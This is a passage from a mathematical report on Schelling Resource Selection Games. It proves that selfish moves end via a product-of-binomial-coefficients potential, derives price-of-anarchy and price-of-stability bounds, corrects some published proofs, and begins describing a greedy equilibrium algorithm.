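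A computer can solve small instances exactly by checking every assignment. Twenty agents with two options each have about a million. Agents of the same type with the same options are interchangeable, so only the number of them who choose each resource matters. Three groups of 250 families, with each family choosing between two schools, have 2⁷⁵⁰ assignments but only 251³, or about 16 million, distinct outcomes.

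*Integer programming*, a standard technique for optimising a sum over whole-number choices, can handle somewhat larger instances. Welfare depends on shares, which are not sums, so a table lists in advance the welfare of every possible mixture of users at each resource. The program then selects one mixture for each resource, subject to the constraint that the agents can produce the whole selection. With 100 red agents, 100 blue agents and five resources, the table has 5 × 101 × 101 = 51,005 entries. Testing would be needed to show how quickly a solver handles this. In a different assignment problem, Biró and Gudmundsson (2020) found that an integer program quickly solved a real kindergarten allocation and large simulated ones.

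If the instance is too large for that, one can start from some assignment and keep moving single agents as long as each move raises total welfare. The optimum is at least as good as the final assignment, so a ratio computed from that assignment can understate the loss but not overstate it. For example, suppose τ = 1 and there are three resources. Red agent A can use 1 or 3, blue agent B can use 1 or 2, and red agent C and blue agent D can each use 2 or 3. If A and B share resource 1, C is alone on 2 and D is alone on 3, welfare is 3. This is an impact-aware equilibrium, and no single move raises welfare. But welfare would be 4 with both red agents on 3 and both blue agents on 2.

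The estimates for this game and the six-agent example err in opposite directions:

| Value used for the optimum | Ratio in the six-agent example | Ratio with four agents and three resources |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound τn | 6/3.5 ≈ 1.71 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| Exact optimum | 3.6/3.5 ≈ 1.03 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| Local improvement from the equilibrium | 3.6/3.5 ≈ 1.03 | 3/3 = 1 |

The true ratio for that equilibrium must lie between the two estimates. For the six-agent example, the tighter bound of 4.5 narrows the range to between 1.03 and 1.29. If the instance has other equilibria, the worst may be further from the optimum than the one examined.

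## Checking whether selfish moves come to an end

Selfish agents may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Milchtaich and Zalkind give an example with three identical resources, three sociable players and one loner. Nobody wants to move if the sociable players share one resource and the loner uses another. But suppose the loner starts on resource 1, one sociable player on resource 2 and the other two on resource 3. The player on resource 2 joins the loner, who moves to resource 2. She follows, the loner returns to resource 1, and all four are back where they began. Each move benefits the player who makes it, so the cycle can repeat forever. The sociable player who keeps moving would do even better by joining the pair on resource 3, which would end the cycle, but an improving move need not be the best one available.

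Ruling out loops of selfish moves in a Schelling Resource Selection Game requires a potential function. Which function works depends on whether agents take their own arrival into account when they evaluate a move.

### Moves that ignore one's own arrival

If τ = 1 and agents ignore their own arrival, social welfare itself is a potential. Suppose a red agent leaves a resource with n₁ users, B₁ of them blue, for a resource with n₂ users, B₂ of them blue. A resource's contribution to welfare, (R² + B²)/(R + B), equals R − B + 2B²/(R + B). Her departure therefore changes the contribution of the old resource by −1 + 2B₁²/(n₁(n₁ − 1)), and her arrival changes that of the new one by 1 − 2B₂²/(n₂(n₂ + 1)). The ones cancel, which leaves

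$$\Delta W = 2\left(\frac{B_1^2}{n_1(n_1-1)} - \frac{B_2^2}{n_2(n_2+1)}\right).$$

The first fraction is larger than the square of the blue share at the resource she leaves, and the second is no larger than the square of the blue share at the resource she joins. If the new resource was empty, the second fraction counts as 0. An agent who ignores her own arrival moves only if she sees a higher red share, and so a lower blue share, at the new resource than at her current one. Welfare therefore rises with every such move, as Gadea Harder and colleagues proved.

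Suppose one resource has two red and three blue users and another has one of each. The red share is 2/5 at the first resource and 1/2 at the second, so a red agent at the first moves to the second. Welfare rises from 2.6 + 1 = 3.6 to 2.5 + 1.67 = 4.17. The formula gives the same increase, 2(9/20 − 1/6) ≈ 0.57.

Welfare calculated as if τ were 1 can also be used to show that play ends at lower thresholds, although it is no longer the actual welfare. If one capped share is higher than another, the corresponding uncapped share is higher too, so every impact-blind improving move at a lower threshold is also one at τ = 1. Each such move therefore raises the welfare calculated at τ = 1, and play must end because there are finitely many assignments. Actual welfare can fall along the way, as it did in the eight-agent example with τ = 3/5.

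### Why welfare fails when agents count their own arrival

In the six-agent example, an impact-aware move at τ = 1 lowers welfare from 3.6 to 3.5. Gadea Harder and colleagues give another example, in which a red agent leaves a resource with 100 users, 19 of them red, for one with ten users, one of them red. As printed, the example does not quite work, because the move would reduce the agent's share of red users from 19 per cent to 18.2 per cent (two of eleven). If 18 of the 100 users are red instead of 19, the agent does move.

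The red agent gains only 0.002 by moving. The nine blue users she joins lose about 0.74 between them, because one newcomer noticeably changes the shares in a group of ten, while the 82 blue users she leaves gain only about 0.68. The other red agents she leaves lose slightly more in total than the one she joins gains. Total welfare falls by about 0.11. By the formula for ΔW, this can happen because the blue share at her destination was 90 per cent before she arrived, higher than the 82 per cent at the resource she left. An agent who ignored the effect of her own arrival would not have moved there.

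### The proof for thresholds up to one half

Gadea Harder and colleagues nevertheless proved that impact-aware moves always end if τ is at most 1/2. Their proof combines two measures, one of which is the size of the larger colour group at each resource, added up over all resources. In the miniature city of the first section, where τ = 1/2, North started with three red families and one blue, and South with two of each, so this sum was 3 + 2 = 5. The three moves raised it to 6, 7 and then 8, the maximum for eight families.

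The sum never falls when an agent moves. Her share is below τ before the move, so she is in the minority at the resource she leaves, and the larger group there loses nobody. If her colour makes up at least half of the users at her destination, or if nobody is there, her arrival adds one to the sum. The sum can increase at most n times in a game with n agents.

The remaining possibility is that she goes from one minority to another, which leaves the sum unchanged. For this case, Gadea Harder and colleagues list all the agents' utilities from highest to lowest. The majority she joins still makes up at least half of the users after she arrives, so its members keep the full utility τ. The only agents who lose are those of her own colour whom she left behind, and they had the same utility as she did, which is less than she has now. Reading down the list from the top, the first entry to change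 is therefore an increase. Utilities can take only finitely many values, so only finitely many such moves can occur in a row. (Gadea Harder and colleagues also use the list when an agent joins a majority of her own colour, but the sum covers that case by itself.)

Both measures fail at higher thresholds. For example, when the red agent leaves the 100 users, with τ = 1 and no other resources, the larger groups have 82 and 9 members both before and after, so the sum does not change. The nine blue users at the top of the list drop from 0.9 to 0.82, and no one else reaches 0.9. Gadea Harder and colleagues conjectured that moves end for every τ but did not prove it.

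The conjecture goes beyond the existence of equilibria, which Alimi and colleagues have since proved for every τ. The conjecture has a short proof, worked out for this report.

### A potential for every threshold

Rosenthal's sum fails for own-type shares because it depends on the order in which families arrive. Multiplying the families' shares on arrival, instead of adding them, gives the same result in any order. For two red families and one blue, the product is 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 in the order red, red, blue and 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 in the order blue, red, red.

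This holds in general. A red agent who arrives as the m-th user and the j-th red one has a share of j/m. Once R red and B blue agents have arrived, the numerators have multiplied to R!B! and the denominators to (R + B)!, whatever the order. Turned upside down, the product is the binomial coefficient "R + B choose R", which counts the ways to pick which users are the red ones. Multiplying these coefficients over all resources gives a single number for the whole assignment:

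$$P = \prod_r \binom{R_r+B_r}{R_r}.$$

If a red agent leaves a resource with R₁ red agents among its n₁ users, the coefficient there shrinks by the factor R₁/n₁. If she joins a resource with R₂ red agents among n₂ users, the coefficient there grows by the factor (n₂ + 1)/(R₂ + 1). Together,

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}} = \frac{R_1/n_1}{(R_2+1)/(n_2+1)} = \frac{\text{her old share}}{\text{her new share}}.$$

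The same holds for a blue agent, because choosing which users are red also determines which are blue. For every τ, an improving move raises the mover's own-type share and so lowers P. Since P is a whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ, it can fall only finitely many times, so impact-aware moves always end.

In the six-agent example, P is 1 × 10 = 10 when the free agent uses resource 2 and 2 × 4 = 8 when she uses resource 1. The ratio of the second value to the first is 0.8, which is her old share of 2/5 divided by her new share of 1/2. The red agent who leaves the 100 users lowers P by exactly 1 per cent, while the other three measures fail on that move. In the miniature city, P falls from 24 to 10, then to 4, then to 1. P equals 1 if and only if no resource has users of both colours.

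P counts the ways the colours could be spread over the users, so it measures mixing, and its logarithm is a form of entropy. It does not measure welfare. In the six-agent example, the same move lowers both P and welfare. The proof also doesn't show that play ends soon, since 2ⁿ is enormous even for a few dozen agents.

This proof has consequences that the earlier ones lack. An assignment with the lowest possible P is an equilibrium for every τ, since no agent can raise her share by moving. The proof also covers agents with different thresholds, as Schelling's residents had, or with any other utility that never decreases as the own-type share rises. Since every impact-blind improving move is also an impact-aware one, the moves end even if some agents count their own arrival and others ignore it.

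It matters that agents move one at a time. Suppose each of two resources has a blue user who must stay there and a red user who can use either, with τ = 1. Each red agent would raise her share from 1/2 to 2/3 by joining the other. If one moves, the other is content and P falls from 4 to 3. If both move at once, they swap places and face the same choice again.

### More than two types

With more than two types, a multinomial coefficient replaces each binomial one, which counts the ways to divide the users among the types. For two red users, one blue and one green, it is 4!/(2! × 1! × 1!) = 12. A move again multiplies the product by the old share divided by the new one, so play ends with any number of types.

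Gadea Harder and colleagues correctly state that impact-blind play still ends when there are more than two types, but welfare is then no longer a potential. Suppose one resource has ten red, ten blue and ten green users, another has four red and seven blue, and τ = 1. A red agent at the first resource who ignores her own arrival prefers the second, where 4/11 of the users are red, to her own, where 1/3 are. When she moves, welfare falls from 15.91 to 15.86. The ten green agents she leaves gain little, while the seven blue agents she joins lose more because they had been a large majority.

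### Where the product comes from

When τ = 1, taking logarithms of agents' shares turns the game into one of Rosenthal's congestion games, and his potential for it is −log P. The logarithm of an agent's share is the logarithm of the number of users of her type minus the logarithm of the number of all users, and each term depends only on a headcount. Rosenthal allowed agents to use several resources, so one can treat a red family at North as using both "North", whose value falls as more families use it, and "red at North", whose value rises as more red families use it.

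*Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences* (Milchtaich, 2009) uses the same technique for games where players care only about how many others share their resource. If a player's cost is a personal constant for the resource times a crowding cost, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing anyone's preferences. Rosenthal's argument then applies despite the personal constants, provided that all players add equally to the crowding. For players who each use one resource, *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Constants* shows that a potential exists whether the constants are added or multiplied.

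The same device, applied to shares, can account for differences in quality and distance, which the Schelling Resource Selection Game leaves out. Suppose each agent's utility is her own-type share times a personal constant for the resource she uses. Then P divided by the product of the constants for all agents' current choices falls with every improving move. In the six-agent example, suppose resource 2 is closer to the free agent's home and she values any share there 1.3 times as much. Staying is then worth 1.3 × 2/5 = 0.52 to her, more than the 1/2 she would get on resource 1. The adjusted product is 10/1.3 ≈ 7.7 if she stays and 8 if she moves, so the social optimum has become an equilibrium. The calculation does not cover a fixed bonus added to the share.

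The argument also assumes that every agent has the same weight. If some families send three children to a school and others send one, a move no longer changes P by the ratio of the shares. Unequal weights can leave an ordinary congestion game without a pure equilibrium. Milchtaich constructs an example with eight players and five resources, in which players differ only in their weights and in their fixed costs for each resource. That game doesn't involve types, so it doesn't show whether weighted shares could have the same effect.

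*Stability and Segregation in Group Formation* (Milchtaich and Winter, 2001) studies an even closer relative of the game. People join one of a fixed number of groups, each open to everybody, and want the group's average characteristic to be close to their own. In one version, they count themselves in the average. If the only characteristics are 0 and 1, the distance to the average is then the share of the other type, so this version is the Schelling Resource Selection Game with τ = 1 and free access. For characteristics anywhere on a line, the paper proves that a stable division into two groups exists and that moves in a random order lead to one, but it has neither a proof nor a counterexample for three or more groups. P does not settle that case, but it shows that with two characteristics moves end in any order and for any number of groups.

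Types make this easier because two people are either alike or not. Milchtaich and Winter place five people at points in a plane, and each wants a small average distance to the other members of her group. There are 30 ways to divide them into two groups, and none is stable.

### When people want an ideal mix

All of this assumes that agents want more of their own type, or at least don't mind it. Zeiler drops that assumption. All his agents have the same *ideal share*, between 0 and 1. An agent's utility rises until her own-type share reaches the ideal, then falls, reaching 0 when everyone at her resource is of her type.

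Suppose two resources each have one red and one blue user who cannot leave, and one more red agent can use either. The resource she uses is always two thirds red, and the other is always half red. If her ideal share is 1/2 and she ignores the effect of her own arrival, she switches back and forth forever, so the game has no impact-blind equilibrium. In Zeiler's model, this happens whenever her ideal share is below 3/5, because shares of 1/2 and 2/3 are equally good when the ideal is 3/5. If she counted her own arrival, she would stay where she is, since either resource would be two thirds red with her there.

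Agents who count their own arrival can get into a different loop. Suppose two resources each have two red users who cannot leave, one blue and one red agent are free to use either resource, and the ideal share is 1/2. If both free agents are on resource 1, the blue agent has a share of 1/4 and moves to resource 2, where she has 1/3. The red agent is now at a resource with only red users, which is worth nothing to her, so she follows and gets a share of 3/4. The blue agent then goes back to resource 1, and the cycle repeats. This is the same chase as that of the sociable player and the loner, except that these two agents have identical preferences and differ only in how common their colours are. Zeiler shows that this game has no equilibrium for any ideal share above 3/11 and up to 1/2.

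His results give the ideal shares for which moves always end. They depend on the accessibility graph, and in general on d, the largest number of agents who can use any one resource:

| Who can reach what | Agents ignore their own arrival | Agents count their own arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A ring, where each agent has two resources and each resource two agents | any ideal share | any ideal share |
| A binary tree, which has no loops and at most three links at each agent or resource | 3/5 or more | 1/2 or less |
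| Any pattern of access | d(d − 2)/(d² − d − 1) or more | unsettled at (d − 1)/(d² − d − 1) or less |

For other ideal shares, he constructs games without an equilibrium, though his construction in the bottom right cell requires d to be at least 4. The bottom left result covers only utilities that rise and fall in straight lines.

The ranges in the last row shrink quickly as more agents can use each resource. For agents who ignore their own arrival, the bound is 80/89, or about 0.90, when ten agents can use a resource. With a hundred agents, it is 0.99 and the other bound is about 0.01. So if a hundred families can reach a school, moves are not guaranteed to end when families want 30 or 70 per cent of the school to be from their own group.

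These are worst cases, and some are less worrying than others. In the first loop with a hundred agents, the free agent has a share of 99/100 and sees 98/99 at the other resource. With an ideal of 1/2 and straight-line utility, she expects to gain about 1 per cent by moving, so a slight inconvenience would stop her. The chase is harder to stop, because the red agent's utility rises from 0 to a positive value, and no multiplicative tolerance can rule out such a move. This depends on the assumption that a school with only one's own group is worth nothing.

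Another calculation made for this report uses the product P to fill the two gaps in the last row. It applies to agents who count their own arrival and whose ideal share is at most (d − 1)/(d² − d − 1). For these agents, a lower own-type share is never worse, and a share of 1 gives them zero utility. Every improving move therefore lowers the mover's share and raises P. Since P cannot exceed 2ⁿ, improving moves must end.

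Suppose agents ignore their own arrival and their ideal is at least d(d − 2)/(d² − d − 1). A higher share is then never worse as long as it stays below 1, so a move away from a mixed resource lowers P. Moves away from a resource with users of only one type raise P, but only finitely many can occur. Such a resource looks worthless to agents of both types, so nobody joins it and it can only empty out. After the last of these moves, every move lowers P until play ends. The argument does not require linear utilities.

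Agents who count their own arrival will join a resource used only by the other type, because their presence makes it mixed. They can keep refilling the resources that others abandon, so the moves that raise P may never run out. In the chase, P goes from 4 to 3 when the blue agent flees and back to 4 when the red agent follows.

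## Bounding the worst and the best equilibrium

The price of anarchy of the Schelling Resource Selection Game has an exact formula, even though the optimum of a single game can be too hard to compute. To derive the formula, Gadea Harder and colleagues replace the optimum with its upper bound, τn, and work out how low the average utility of one resource's users can fall. If that average is always at least a, every assignment has a welfare of at least a·n, so the optimum is at most τ/a times the welfare of any equilibrium. They then build games with equilibria that come arbitrarily close to this ratio, so no smaller bound is possible.

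The formula covers every game, since equilibria of both kinds always exist, as Alimi and colleagues showed for impact-aware agents.

### The least that a resource's users can get

At a given resource, the majority is the more numerous colour and x is the share of the other colour, so x is at most 1/2.

Suppose the majority's share, 1 − x, is at least τ. Each majority agent then gets τ. If x is also at least τ, everyone has the maximum. Otherwise each minority agent gets x, and the average utility is

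$$(1-x)\,\tau + x\cdot x = \tau - x(\tau - x).$$

The product x(τ − x) is largest at x = τ/2, where it equals τ²/4, so the average is never below τ − τ²/4. With 100 users and τ = 1/2, the average is 0.5 if 0 or 50 users are blue, 0.46 if 10 or 40 are blue, and 0.4375 if 25 are blue. The average is lowest at an intermediate size because a small minority is badly off but contains few users, while a large one is nearly satisfied.

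Now suppose the majority's share is below τ. Nobody reaches the threshold, so each agent's utility is her own-type share. Pair each minority agent with a majority agent. The two utilities in each pair add up to 1, and every majority agent left over has utility at least 1/2. The average utility is therefore at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when the types are evenly split.

If τ is at most 1/2, a majority always reaches the threshold, so only the bound τ − τ²/4 matters. For higher thresholds, a resource can be in either situation, and the lower of the two bounds applies. They are equal at τ = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Dividing τ by the lower bound gives

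$$\text{price of anarchy} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{4}{4-\tau} & \text{if } \tau \le 2-\sqrt2,\\[2mm] 2\tau & \text{if } \tau \ge 2-\sqrt2. \end{cases}$$

The formula is the same for impact-aware and impact-blind equilibria. It gives 1.07 at τ = 1/4, 1.14 at τ = 1/2 and 1.17 where its two parts meet, then rises linearly to 2 at τ = 1. Agents who only want to avoid being outnumbered (τ = 1/2) can lose at most an eighth of the optimal welfare, while agents who want nobody but their own type (τ = 1) can lose up to half.

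### Games that come close to the bound

A bad equilibrium needs a resource with the worst mixture and agents who could gain by moving elsewhere together but not alone. Gadea Harder and colleagues construct such an equilibrium with three resources, one that the agents share and two that they could move to.

Let τ = 1, and suppose 50 red and 50 blue agents can use the shared resource. These red agents can also use the red escape, and these blue agents the blue escape. Two more red and two more blue agents can use either escape. At the optimum, all 52 red agents use the red escape and all 52 blue agents use the blue escape, so the welfare is 104.

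In the bad equilibrium, the 100 agents are all on the shared resource. Of the other four, the two blue agents are on the red escape and the two red agents are on the blue escape. These four have utility 1 and no reason to move. A red agent on the shared resource has utility 1/2 and would get 1/3 on the red escape, where she would join two blue agents. The same holds for the blue agents, with the colours swapped. Welfare is 50 + 4 = 54, so the ratio is 104/54, or about 1.93. With 5,000 agents of each colour on the shared resource, the ratio is 10,004/5,004, or about 1.999. The smallest game in this family is the one from the section on optimal assignments, with four agents, three resources and a ratio of 4/3. It has one agent of each colour on the shared resource and one agent on each escape.

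For τ = 1/2, the worst mixture on the shared resource has a minority of one quarter. In an example with 108 agents, 75 red and 25 blue agents use the shared resource, and four agents of the wrong colour use each escape. The optimum gives every agent utility 1/2, for a welfare of 54. In the equilibrium, the 25 blue agents on the shared resource get 1/4 each and the other 83 agents get 1/2 each, for a welfare of 6.25 + 41.5 = 47.75. The blue agents stay because each would get only 1/5 by moving to the blue escape. The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is about 1.13, and it approaches 8/7 as the number of agents on the shared resource grows with the mixture fixed.

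In both the conference paper and the longer version, Gadea Harder and colleagues use the minority of τ/2 for thresholds above 2 − √2 and the even split for those below. The two lower bounds show that this should be reversed. At τ = 1/2, an even split satisfies everybody and loses nothing. At τ = 3/4, a minority of 3/8 leaves an average of 0.53 and a ratio of only 1.41, while an even split gives the full 1.5. The theorem is correct, and swapping the mixtures repairs the proof.

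A few agents moving together can break these equilibria. At τ = 1, if three red agents moved together from the shared resource to the red escape, each would have a share of 3/5 instead of 1/2. The remaining red agents would then gain by following one at a time. The definition of equilibrium rules out only profitable moves by single agents, and the whole loss in this family comes from that restriction.

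Impact-blind agents can suffer the full loss in much smaller games, even without limits on access. In the four-agent example from the second section, with one red and one blue user on each of two resources, the mixed equilibrium has a welfare of 2 and the optimum has 4τ for any τ of at least 1/2, so the ratio is exactly 2τ. For τ = 1/2, let each of two resources have three red users and one blue user. Both resources have the same mixture, so all eight agents stay. The welfare is 3.5, while separating the colours would give 4, so the ratio is exactly 8/7. For impact-aware agents with τ above 2 − √2, no game reaches 2τ exactly, because every resource would have to be evenly split, and then any agent with access to a second resource would gain by moving there.

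### A bound on every assignment

The upper bound holds for every assignment, not only for equilibria, because the average utility at a resource depends only on its mixture. The price of anarchy is therefore also the largest possible ratio between the welfare of the best and the worst assignment, so requiring equilibrium does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

Schelling resource selection is unusual in that its price of anarchy mostly reflects how utility is defined. An agent's loss when she is outnumbered is partly offset by the gain of those who outnumber her. In the cost-sharing games of Anshelevich and colleagues, the price of anarchy does reflect selfish behaviour, because no equilibrium with k users costs more than k times the optimum, while an assignment that puts everyone on a needlessly expensive link can cost arbitrarily more.

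The bound applies to β-approximate equilibria for every β. It also applies while agents are still moving, even if they never settle down. In the example where two red agents keep swapping places because they move at the same time, no equilibrium is ever reached, but welfare is always at least half of the optimum.

In some games, equilibria are still much better than other assignments. With free access, at least two resources and τ = 1, every equilibrium of impact-aware agents separates the colours and achieves the optimal welfare, while an assignment that mixes the colours evenly achieves only half of it.

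The bound also tightens when one colour is much more common than the other. For τ = 1, a calculation made here uses the inequality

$$\sum_r \frac{R_r^2}{n_r} \ge \frac{\left(\sum_r R_r\right)^2}{\sum_r n_r},$$

a form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in which n_r is the number of users of resource r and R_r the number of red ones. Adding the same inequality for blue shows that R red and B blue agents always have a welfare of at least (R² + B²)/(R + B). The lowest value occurs when every resource has the same mixture as the population. In the six-agent example, with four red and two blue agents, this gives 20/6, or about 3.33, and the two possible assignments have 3.5 and 3.6.

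If a share q of the agents is blue, the ratio is therefore at most 1/(q² + (1 − q)²). This bound is 2 when the colours are equally common, 1.47 when a fifth of the agents are blue and 1.22 when a tenth are. The three-resource construction also approaches these bounds if the shared resource has the same mix of colours as the population and enough red agents occupy the blue escape.

### More than two types

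Gadea Harder and colleagues' formula for the price of anarchy can fail with more than two types, although they remark in a footnote that it and several of their other theorems still hold. For a counterexample, let τ = 1 and suppose that 50 red, 50 blue and 50 green agents use a shared resource. Each colour also has its own escape resource. Three blue agents occupy the red escape, three green agents the blue one, and three red agents the green one. These nine agents can also use the escape of their own colour.

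In the optimum, everyone moves to the escape of her own colour, and welfare is 159. Everyone staying on the shared resource is also an equilibrium, because an agent there has a share of 1/3 and would have only 1/4 if she moved alone. Welfare is then 50 + 9 = 59, so the ratio is about 2.69, which exceeds the supposed maximum of 2. The ratio approaches 3 as the shared resource grows. The proof for two types fails here at the pairing step, because the shares of a red and a blue agent add up to 1 only if no other colour is present.

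With t types, the lower bound on the average utility can be worked out in the same way (the calculation was made here). A resource where two types have both reached the threshold is never the worst. Moving users from one of these types to the other, until one drops below τ, lowers the average. So at most one type at the worst resource has reached the threshold, and the others should be equal in size, since that makes the sum of their squared shares smallest. This leaves two candidates. Either all t types have a share of 1/t, and the average is 1/t, or one satisfied majority faces t − 1 minorities with a share of τ/2 each. Every such minority lowers the average by τ²/4, so it comes to τ − (t − 1)τ²/4. The price of anarchy is then

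$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{4}{4-(t-1)\tau} & \text{if } \tau \le \dfrac{2}{t+\sqrt t},\\[2mm] t\tau & \text{if } \tau \ge \dfrac{2}{t+\sqrt t}. \end{cases}$$

For t = 2, this is the published formula. Games with a shared resource and one escape for each type approach the bound if enough agents of the wrong type occupy each escape.

| Number of types | τ = 1/4 | τ = 1/2 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 2 |
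| 3 | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

A threshold of 1/2 is mild with two types, since an evenly mixed school gives everybody a share of 1/2. With ten types that share falls to 1/10, so the same threshold is strict. The reassuring figures for two types therefore don't carry over to a city with many groups. In Schelling games on graphs, Agarwal and colleagues found a ratio close to the number of types when all types are equally large, and far larger ratios in other cases.

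### The best equilibrium when agents ignore their own arrival

With impact-blind agents, two types and τ = 1, every improving move raises welfare. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

Gadea Harder and colleagues reuse this fact for lower thresholds. Let A be an optimal assignment for τ = 1. An impact-blind improving move at any threshold is also one at τ = 1, so A is an impact-blind equilibrium for every τ. Capping utilities at τ preserves at least a fraction τ of A's welfare, because an agent with share s still gets at least τs. Before the cap, A's welfare is at least that of the assignment that is optimal at τ, and the cap can only lower the latter's welfare. The price of stability is therefore at most 1/τ.

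The bound of 1/τ on the price of stability is good for high thresholds but weak for low ones, where the price of anarchy bound of 2τ is tighter. The two bounds are equal at τ = 1/√2, or about 0.71, where both are √2. The price of stability is therefore at most √2, or about 1.41.

A sharper estimate of what the cap costs, made here, brings this down to about 1.21. The factor τ is exact for an agent whose share is 1, but such an agent has all she can get after the cap, so a resource used by one colour only cannot be far from optimal. An estimate that takes this into account compares a resource's average utility with the cap, a_τ, to its average without the cap, a₁. For τ of at least 2/3,

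$$a_\tau \ge (1-\tau) + (2\tau-1)\,a_1.$$

The two sides are equal if the resource has only one colour or is evenly split. In between, if the majority's share is below τ, the cap has no effect, and the left side exceeds the right by (1 − τ)(2a₁ − 1). If the majority's share is above τ, the excess is x(3τ − 2 + (3 − 4τ)x), where x is the minority's share. Neither expression is negative for these thresholds.

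Now add this up over all agents in A. The optimum's welfare, W*, is at most τn, so n is at least W*/τ. The welfare of A without the cap is at least W*. Together, these give A a capped welfare of at least

$$\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau} + 2\tau - 1\right)W^* = \frac{1-2\tau+2\tau^2}{\tau}\,W^*.$$

The price of stability is therefore at most τ/(1 − 2τ + 2τ²). This bound is 1 at τ = 1 and 1.2 at τ = 2/3, and it is highest at τ = 1/√2, where it equals (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. For thresholds between 2 − √2 and 2/3, the same method with the weights τ²/(8τ − 4) and 1 − τ²/(4τ − 2) gives the bound 4/(4 − τ), which is at most 1.2. Below 2 − √2, the price of anarchy is already at most 1.17.

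However, Gadea Harder and colleagues prove that the price of stability is above 1 for every positive τ up to 1/2. In an instance of their construction with τ = 1/2, resource 1 has seven red and five blue users, and resource 2 has one blue user. Only one agent has a choice, a blue agent on resource 1 who can also use resource 2. If she stays, welfare is 73/12, or about 6.08. But blue agents make up only 5/12 of the users on resource 1 and all of the users on resource 2, so she gains 1/12 by moving. Her move lowers the blue share on resource 1 to 4/11, so the four remaining blue agents lose about 0.21 in total. The red agents were already satisfied and gain nothing. Welfare falls to 131/22, or about 5.95, in the only equilibrium, so the price of stability in this instance is about 1.02.

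The loss is larger when more agents have a choice. In a variation calculated here, 101 red and 41 blue agents are fixed on resource 1, one blue agent is fixed on resource 2, and 59 more blue agents can use either. If all 59 choose resource 1, its blue share is 100/201, just below the threshold, and welfare is 100.75. Each of the 59 would still gain slightly by moving to resource 2, and each move increases the others' gain from moving. In the only equilibrium, all 59 are on resource 2, the blue share on resource 1 is 41/142, and welfare is 92.34. The ratio of the two welfare values is 1.09, and it tends to 1.094 as the numbers of agents grow in proportion.

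At τ = 1/2, the price of stability is therefore between 1.094 and 8/7, which is the price of anarchy. Choosing the best equilibrium instead of the worst improves the guarantee by less than 5 per cent at this threshold. The agents in both examples would make the same moves if they counted their own arrival, so the same range applies to impact-aware equilibria.

The argument for τ = 1 also fails with more than two types, contrary to the footnote. In the previous section's example with three colours, a red agent's impact-blind move lowered welfare from 15.91 to 15.86. If nobody else is free to move, the only equilibrium has the lower welfare, because she has no reason to return. The loss is tiny, but it means the price of stability is above 1.

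### The best equilibrium when agents count their own arrival

Even with two types and τ = 1, impact-aware agents can fail to reach the optimal welfare. The six-agent example has only one impact-aware equilibrium, and its welfare is 3.5, while the optimum is 3.6. The price of stability is therefore at least 36/35, or about 1.03.

The welfare loss is greater in a larger version of the same game, worked out for this report. The main resource has 101 red users and 50 blue users who cannot leave. There are also 50 small resources, each with one red user who cannot leave, and 50 free blue agents, each of whom can use the main resource or her own small resource. If all the free agents use the main resource, the blue share there is 100/201, and total welfare is 150.5. But each free agent can get 1/2 by moving to her small resource. The first to move gains less than 0.0025, while the red agent she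 joins loses 1/2. In the only equilibrium, all 50 free agents have moved, and welfare is 134.1. The ratio of the two welfare totals is 1.12, and it approaches 9/8 as all the numbers of agents and resources grow in proportion.

As in the six-agent example, the optimum is an impact-blind equilibrium but not an impact-aware one. Better information makes the best equilibrium worse in this game, although the worst-case ratio for the worst equilibrium is the same for both kinds of agents.

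Gadea Harder and colleagues give no upper bound on the price of stability for impact-aware agents other than the price of anarchy. The potential P, the product of binomial coefficients from the previous section, gives an upper bound for τ = 1. The method, which Anshelevich and colleagues used for cost sharing, compares the potential with welfare at both the optimum and an equilibrium.

Let the loss of an assignment be n minus its welfare, which is the sum of 2RB/(R + B) over its resources. Consider a resource with m users, a share x of whom are in the minority. Its loss is 2x(1 − x)m, and the base-2 logarithm of its binomial coefficient has limits on both sides:

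- It is at least the loss. The coefficient is at least (1/x)^{xm}, and log₂(1/x) is at least 2(1 − x) when x is at most 1/2.
- It is at most 2m√(x(1 − x)), because the logarithm is at most m times the entropy of the mixture, and the entropy in bits is at most 2√(x(1 − x)).

Let E be the assignment with the lowest P, which is an equilibrium, and let ℓ be the optimum's loss per agent. The loss of E is at most log₂ P at E, and this is at most log₂ P at the optimum. Since the square root is a concave function, averaging the upper limit over the optimum's resources shows that log₂ P is at most n√(2ℓ) there. The loss of E per agent is therefore at most √(2ℓ). It is also at most 1/2, like that of any assignment. The ratio between the two assignments' welfare satisfies

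$$\frac{W_{\text{opt}}}{W_E} \le \frac{1-\ell}{1-\min\left\{\tfrac12,\ \sqrt{2\ell}\right\}}.$$

The right side is largest when √(2ℓ) = 1/2, that is, when ℓ = 1/8, and its value there is (7/8)/(1/2) = 7/4.

For impact-aware agents at τ = 1, the price of stability is therefore between 9/8 and 7/4, while the price of anarchy is 2. Both bounds on the price of stability leave room for improvement, because the upper bound comes from inequalities that are not tight at the same mixtures and the lower bound from a single family of games. The formula gives a much stronger guarantee than the worst-case bound when the optimum's welfare is close to the maximum. If the optimum has 98 per cent of the maximum welfare, some equilibrium has at least 80 per cent, and if the optimum separates the colours completely, so does E.

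## Computing an equilibrium or a near-equilibrium

An equilibrium can be computed even in large games where computing the optimum is infeasible. For impact-blind agents, a greedy algorithm finds one very quickly. Agents who count their own arrival may still want to move after the greedy algorithm finishes, but two slower methods handle this case.

### A greedy algorithm for impact-blind agents

Gadea Harder and colleagues build an impact-blind equilibrium from scratch, one resource at a time. Red agents choose first, and blue agents wait until they have only one resource left.

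1. Send every blue agent who has only one resource left to that resource.
2. For each resource still in the game, work out the red share it would have if every red agent who can still use it joined the blue agents already there.
3. Pick the resource with the highest such share, and send all those red agents to it. Then remove the resource and its users from the game.
4. Repeat until no resource is left.

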